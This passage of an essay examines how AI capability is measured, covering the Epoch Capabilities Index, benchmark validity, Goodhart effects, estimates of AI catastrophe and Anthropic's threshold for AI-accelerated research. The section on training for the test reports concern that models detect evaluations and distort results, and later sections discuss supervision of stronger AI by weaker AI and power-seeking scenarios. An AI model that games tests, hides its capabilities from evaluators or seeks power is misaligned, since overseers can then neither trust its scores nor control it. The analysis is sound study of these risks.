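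### Are the steps equal?

Lewis argues that the size of the steps depends on the curve Epoch chose. On the logistic curve, a rise from 88 to 98 per cent equals 1.9 units and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent equals 2. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, the first rise would be only about a quarter of the second (10 percentage points against 38). The two curves fit the data about equally well. Lewis notes that in the paper behind the index, the logistic curve explained 86.4 per cent of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8 per cent.

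He concedes that this choice makes little difference to the broad trend. The graph looks much the same if you replace each model's index value with its rank. He worries more about Epoch's assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

The benchmarks also change along with the models. The index began to rise faster in 2024, around when developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so part of the apparent acceleration may come from tests that suit the new models. He calls this evidence far from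 conclusive, because the pattern would look the same if the models really had begun to improve faster and the formula had correctly allowed for steeper tests.

One of Epoch's own results casts doubt on its claim that equal steps on the index should be equally impressive. The paper behind the index estimated that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. The paper suggested that people had got used to the models released in between, or that its estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances result from the formula and need not match anyone's impressions. Impressions are weak evidence about capability, but they are relevant here because Epoch's claim is about how impressive the steps should be.

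The choice of scale matters even more when people compare the index with another measure. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in time horizon. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had time horizons of 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all of computing up to Opus 4.5. On Epoch's rough conversion, the update would equal 6 or 7 points on the index. People who cite the time horizon to show that progress is exponential, or the index to show that it is steady, are drawing a conclusion from their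 choice of scale.

Lewis compares measuring AI with measuring temperature before thermodynamics. Early thermometers could usually show which of two things was hotter. But mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so two thermometers that agreed at two fixed points gave slightly different readings in between, and nobody could say which one's degrees were equal steps in temperature. Kelvin did much to solve this problem in 1848, when he used the theory of heat engines to propose a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. Lewis thinks AI researchers may eventually find something similar, but he expects it to be harder. Different thermometers gave nearly the same trend, while AI measures give trends with different basic shapes, and AI has few fixed points like the freezing of water to check them against.

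In mid-November 2026, three months after Lewis's essay, Epoch still called its scale linear but added that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. With that caveat, Epoch conceded most of what is in dispute. If equal steps on the index need not match equal steps in anything else, they are equal only by the index's own definition. The index is still useful for roughly ranking models, but it is not enough to support a claim that one advance was twice as large as another.

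### What a benchmark tests

Even a scale with equal steps could measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call how well a test measures what it is said to measure its *construct validity*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two ways to check it. Scores on tests of the same ability should broadly agree, so a model that does well on one set of maths problems should do well on another. Scores on tests of different abilities should agree less. If they agree just as closely, all the tests may be measuring something else, such as how well a model follows instructions.

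In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well researchers address such problems. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they used a keyword search, a language model and then 29 expert reviewers to select 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered the same questions about each paper.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common with ideas like "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers often took questions from convenient sources, which can distort the results. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam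 that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still fail when the numbers are larger.

These percentages are rough. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. Still, a reader who sees a score for "reasoning" or "safety" should not assume that anyone has shown the test measures that quality.

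In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores have a more basic problem than careless design. They argue that a capability is a disposition, a fact about what a system would do under certain conditions. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. To measure its fragility, you vary the force and find the point at which the glass breaks. An average score on a mixed set of problems doesn't measure a capability this way, because nobody has worked out what makes the problems hard or varied it systematically.

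Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this with a cup of tea. Someone who has no theory of heat gathers eight makeshift indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids with a mark on each, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. Five of the eight respond when dipped in the tea, so the person records its temperature as "62.5%". Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but a different set of indicators would give a different number for the same tea. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defect.

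They do not think item response theory, as AI researchers usually apply it, solves the problem. Difficulty is then just whatever models tend to fail at, and ability is whatever predicts success. The estimates for one model can also shift when researchers add other models to the comparison. Epoch acknowledges that this happens to its index but says the shifts are slight. By contrast, the resistance of a coil in ohms does not depend on which other coils an electrician has measured.

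Voudouris and colleagues would instead decide in advance what makes a task hard, measure that independently of any model, and then vary it. For arithmetic, a researcher could increase the number of digits and record how the chance of a right answer falls. The researcher might find that a model is right half the time at a certain number of digits, a unit that is the same for every system tested. This is close to what Kelvin wanted when he said that numbers that only rank minerals did not yet measure hardness.

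Arithmetic is an easy case, though. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features of a cybersecurity task make it hard for a language model, or which circumstances make a model likely to deceive. Their kind of measurement needs a theory that does not exist yet, a difficulty Kuhn would have recognised. They give a good account of what an ideal measurement would be, but existing scores may still be useful even if they fall short of it. Even the tea score is some evidence of which of two cups is hotter, as long as you use the same indicators for both.

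### Rankings that carry over to new data

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has the best evidence that benchmarks give knowledge. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put their test data on the internet and competed on it for years, against the advice of statisticians, yet the field made real progress. Hardt argues that this was possible because the rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another, even though their accuracies do not.

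Much of his evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network easily beat other methods at classifying these images, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the "deep learning revolution". *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20 per cent of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, and the contest counted a model as right if any of its five guesses matched the official label. Despite these flaws, models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other sets of images.

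Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt put this to a harder test. They built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping it the same size. They then took six well-known model designs from the ImageNet years and trained each from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next. Six designs is a small sample, but the result suggests that researchers competing on ImageNet had found better methods of learning and had not just learned the quirks of one dataset.

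Hardt's findings and Lewis's criticism are largely compatible. Hardt says that the value of benchmarks lies in ranking models, and Lewis accepts that a higher score usually means a better model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* explains that defenders and critics are often arguing about different uses of benchmarks. Defenders think of a benchmark as a compass that shows researchers which way to go, while critics attack its use as a certificate that a system has reached a certain level.

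AI safety often needs benchmarks that can certify a model as safe. If a developer learns that its new model is better than the old one at planning cyberattacks, the ranking is a reason for concern, but the developer can't tell from it whether either model is safe to release. Hardt's evidence therefore supports using benchmarks to improve AI more than it supports using them to certify safety, the use that Grey and Segerie care about most.

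Hardt also doubts that the rankings of language models are as stable as those of image classifiers. Developers train language models on much of the internet, so outsiders don't know how much material like the test was in each model's training data. A worse model may score higher because it was trained on more of that material. Hardt proposes training every model on the same relevant material just before the test, so that all of them are equally well prepared.

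Hardt sees a harder problem in benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, because these run into paradoxes familiar from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33, compared with 1.67 for B. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth place on that task and its average rank becomes 2, while B's is still 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top in this way.

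### Training for the test

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that competition makes AI tests less informative over time. They define the "measurement trap" using Strathern's formulation that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. AI companies compete on public scores and organise their development around them. Test questions also leak into training data by accident, as OpenAI disclosed for several standard benchmarks in its GPT-4 technical report.

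A company could also cheat deliberately. Gasser and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran during it. They fear that AI models may do something similar without being instructed to, and cite evidence that advanced models can detect when they are being tested. This would be a new form of adversarial Goodhart's law, because the model being measured could itself distort the result, whereas in Vietnam it was officers who inflated the body count.

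Gasser and colleagues overstate how direct this process is when they write that models learn from an evaluation during the evaluation itself. Running a benchmark does not normally change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A score affects later models only if developers act on it, for instance by training on similar tasks or by keeping whichever version scored best. They can decide not to, though competition gives them little reason to hold back.

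They also say that every metric will decay under enough pressure. ImageNet is evidence against this because, on Hardt's account, it guided real improvements for nearly a decade despite fierce competition. That is only partly reassuring, because an image classifier could not recognise that it was being tested. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can train for particular benchmarks and that its index may overestimate some models as a result. It sees some evidence that such training is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, the gap between them and the leading closed models is larger than the index shows.

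Gasser and colleagues propose that regulators use several separate measures, because a single score can hide a loss of safety when something else improves. They also want independent reviewers to check whether each test still measures what it is supposed to, and want benchmarks to expire unless they are revalidated. These steps could show when a test has stopped being useful even for ranking, though they would not give AI capability a proper unit.

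The most prominent complaint about AI benchmarks in 2026 came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration published on 11 September, they accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving such problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

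Famous open problems are hard to fault as tests of mathematical ability. Their answers can't leak because nobody has found them yet, and few people would deny that solving one takes skill. The medallists objected to making the solution the goal. When only people solved these problems, they usually had to understand something new, and other mathematicians learned from them. A company that wants a solution as proof of its model's power has less reason to explain the ideas behind it.

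But a proof is valuable in itself, as a shorter wait is to a hospital patient. Mathematicians want to know whether a statement is true, and they can learn that from a correct proof no matter who or what found it. They can also study the proof, so understanding may come later. The declaration is therefore more convincing as a criticism of what the companies reward than as a reason to think less of the proofs.

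## Putting a probability on AI catastrophe

### The Compton constant

Many people want to know the chance that AI systems will cause a catastrophe, but no benchmark measures it. In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called on companies building superintelligence to calculate the probability that they will lose control of it. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'."

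Tegmark calls this probability the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the air. Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating the odds of this. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian article, puts those odds at slightly less than one in three million. Buck's own article gives about three in a million, roughly nine times as high.

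Probably no one calculated either figure. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later denied that there was any such probability, and the 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller does not contain one. They compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. The loss was greater at every temperature they considered, so the reaction should die out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Compton was probably using odds to express how far he trusted this physics.

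Tegmark puts his own Compton constant at about 90 per cent, assuming that companies race to build such systems. He and three students had studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a scale like chess ratings, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in a debating game and 9 to 14 per cent of the time in three others. These results are a reason to worry about supervision, but inferring a 90 per cent chance of losing control of the world from them requires a good deal of judgement.

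### Risk and uncertainty

Frank Knight, the economist who mocked the Chicago inscription, explained the difficulty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Knight called this *risk*. He used *uncertainty* for situations with no group of similar cases to count, such as a manufacturer's decision to build a larger factory, where the manufacturer will still form some opinion of the chances.

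An AI catastrophe is uncertain in Knight's sense, so anyone who puts a number on it is giving a *subjective probability*, a measure of how strongly they believe it will happen. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 that bets could reveal such beliefs. Someone who would pay at most 5p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains thinks the chance of rain is about 5 per cent. The method works badly for human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

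### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made one of the most careful estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, first circulated in 2021), he broke one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all six premises are true by 2070.

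| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
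| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

According to the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), "highly capable" here means that the systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion.

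The result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If you lower each one by ten points, the product falls to 1.6 per cent. If you raise each by ten points, stopping at 100 per cent, it rises to about 13 per cent, eight times the lower figure. Few people could say why a premise should get 40 per cent rather than 50. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed by far more than this, with estimates ranging from less than 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent.

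Nate Soares objected to Carlsmith's method of multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100 per cent, so a long chain tends to produce a low number whatever its subject. Six steps at 90 per cent each come to only 53 per cent. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways, as Carlsmith acknowledged.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now considers the first premise certain, but keeps his original probabilities for the others, would get 8 per cent. The breakdown is probably more useful than the total, because two people who disagree about the total can use it to find out which premises they disagree about.

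### How far apart the estimates are

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions about world events, debate for months. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent, a gap that the debate did little to close.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group, chosen at random, gave a median of 10 per cent for the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Many respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind.

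Public estimates from 2025 are higher. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Tegmark's figure was 90 per cent, assuming a race. Part of the spread arises because the estimates answer different questions. Extinction by 2100 is a much narrower outcome than things going badly at no particular date. But superforecasters and experts differed by a factor of eight even on the same question.

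### The case against using these numbers

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk. They argue that an insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but AI catastrophe has no such *reference class*. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike that nobody has ever seen because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a similarly tested theory of how advanced AI and society will interact.

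The remaining basis for an estimate is the judgement of forecasters. Some forecasters have good records, but they earned them on questions that resolve within a few years and often resemble earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. They call the estimates speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

The blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* why more data would not easily help. Researchers can plot deaths from terrorist attacks and extend the trend to attacks larger than any so far. Doing the same for deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would reflect today's systems, and people are worried about future ones.

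Narayanan and Kapoor deny that these numbers give knowledge, but they don't conclude that the risk is zero or unimportant, which would be the McNamara fallacy. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But their argument also limits what they can say against restrictions on AI, because if the risk can't be estimated reliably, nobody can be confident that a particular restriction would increase it.

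### What the replies establish

Defenders of probabilities answer that the alternative is usually a vague word. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to that wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Writing about AI has the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that if AI soon begins to improve itself without human help, this is "likely to cause everyone to die". A reader can't tell whether that means 55 per cent or 95. The argument for giving a number seems right even if the number is inaccurate, because readers can learn what an author believes from an unreliable estimate of 5 per cent.

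Another reply is that forecasters can be scored on their accuracy, but this is nearly useless for a single rare event. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions, it separates good forecasters from bad ones. But a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to score the forecasts, and if none happened, the result would barely favour one forecast over another. Suppose one person gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070 and another gives 0.5 per cent. If none happens, the evidence favours the second by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, because the first had given that outcome a 95 per cent chance and the second 99.5 per cent.

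Forecasters of AI catastrophe can be scored on their predictions of earlier events. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. This is a reason to discount the superforecasters' low concern about AI, but not a strong one, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions, and people who were more worried about extinction were not clearly more or less accurate than others.

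Decisions also seem to require probabilities, even if nobody states them. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A government that cares only about expected cost should adopt the rule if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1 per cent. If it refuses, it is acting as though the chance is lower. But it would adopt the rule whether it put the chance at 0.38 per cent or 90 per cent, so its decision shows only whether its estimate is above or below 0.1 per cent. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a policy may need only a rough range. A rough range isn't always enough, though, because the case for a much more expensive rule might depend on whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

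The consultant Douglas Hubbard offers a more general defence of numbers in *How to Measure Anything* (2007). He defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations". By this definition, using evidence to narrow a range counts as measurement, even if the result is not exact. Hubbard also reports that people can learn to give ranges that contain the right answer about as often as they expect, if they have practice and feedback.

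His definition is broad, but it still requires an observation. A person who thinks about AI and writes down 5 per cent has described their uncertainty without reducing it. If they then see a model deceive its developers in a test and move to 8 per cent, the change is based on evidence. Its size, however, depends on how much more likely they think such deception is in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, and nobody has observed enough such worlds to check that judgement. A narrower range is also not necessarily more accurate, as Kelvin's estimates of the Earth's age showed.

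So the replies justify stating probabilities in an argument, where doing so makes beliefs clear, but they give a regulator little reason to trust a particular figure for a rare and unprecedented event.

### Thresholds and risk models

Other industries regulate by probability. Aviation authorities expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler and colleagues consider whether AI companies could do something similar. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Companies had instead been using *capability thresholds*, which are the abilities that trigger a need for stronger safeguards once a model has them.

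A capability threshold is easier to test than a risk threshold, but it doesn't give a reason for setting the limit at a particular level. A risk threshold provides that reason, but somebody has to estimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates became more reliable. This is a sensible compromise, though an unreliable risk estimate can still lead to a capability threshold that is too high or too low.

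SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried to make such estimates less arbitrary. In December 2025 it published nine models of how AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks. The inputs are the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. Experts, along with language models simulating experts, estimate how these would change if AI systems reached certain scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. A computer then draws values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

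In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2 million. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly cost of $100 million. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 12 and the success rate to 7 per cent, the cost doubles to about $202 million, although no input has risen by more than 40 per cent.

Cyberattacks are relatively easy to model because companies and insurers have records of past attacks. The weakest step is inferring the risk of real attacks from benchmark scores. Experts still have to guess at this, and any doubt about what the benchmarks measure carries over into the result. A model of humans losing control of AI would have the same weakness, with no records to start from.

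AI companies are also considering limits that don't involve a probability of harm. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became far more capable.

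### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has a capability threshold for the speed of AI progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company meets it if it can "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would once have made in two. AI's contribution to research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. The concern is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can follow.

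In the autumn of 2026, staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

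The factor of 1.9 can be read as close to a measurement of the threshold only if equal steps on the index are equal amounts of progress. Any claim that progress has doubled depends on this assumption, which is the weakest part of the index. The confidence interval covers noise in the scores but not this assumption. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the data also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so they may be a poor guide to messier work.

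In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still state its overall conclusions, but outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

Even people with access to the data found the threshold hard to apply. Anthropic had estimated in its August risk report that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, yet most of the relevant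 researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so doubling the pace of progress through research alone would require methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the work must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of about 12, but Cotra calls the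 estimate of ten very uncertain, and a different assumption about experiments would change it greatly.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so its changing view appeared in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the first version, dated 26 October. Anthropic also said in that version that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

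A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark results come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late. Some forecasters had also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less strongly here because a forecast of next year's progress, unlike a forecast of catastrophe by 2070, is based on recent data and will soon prove right or wrong. If Anthropic published its forecast, others could score it within a year or so.
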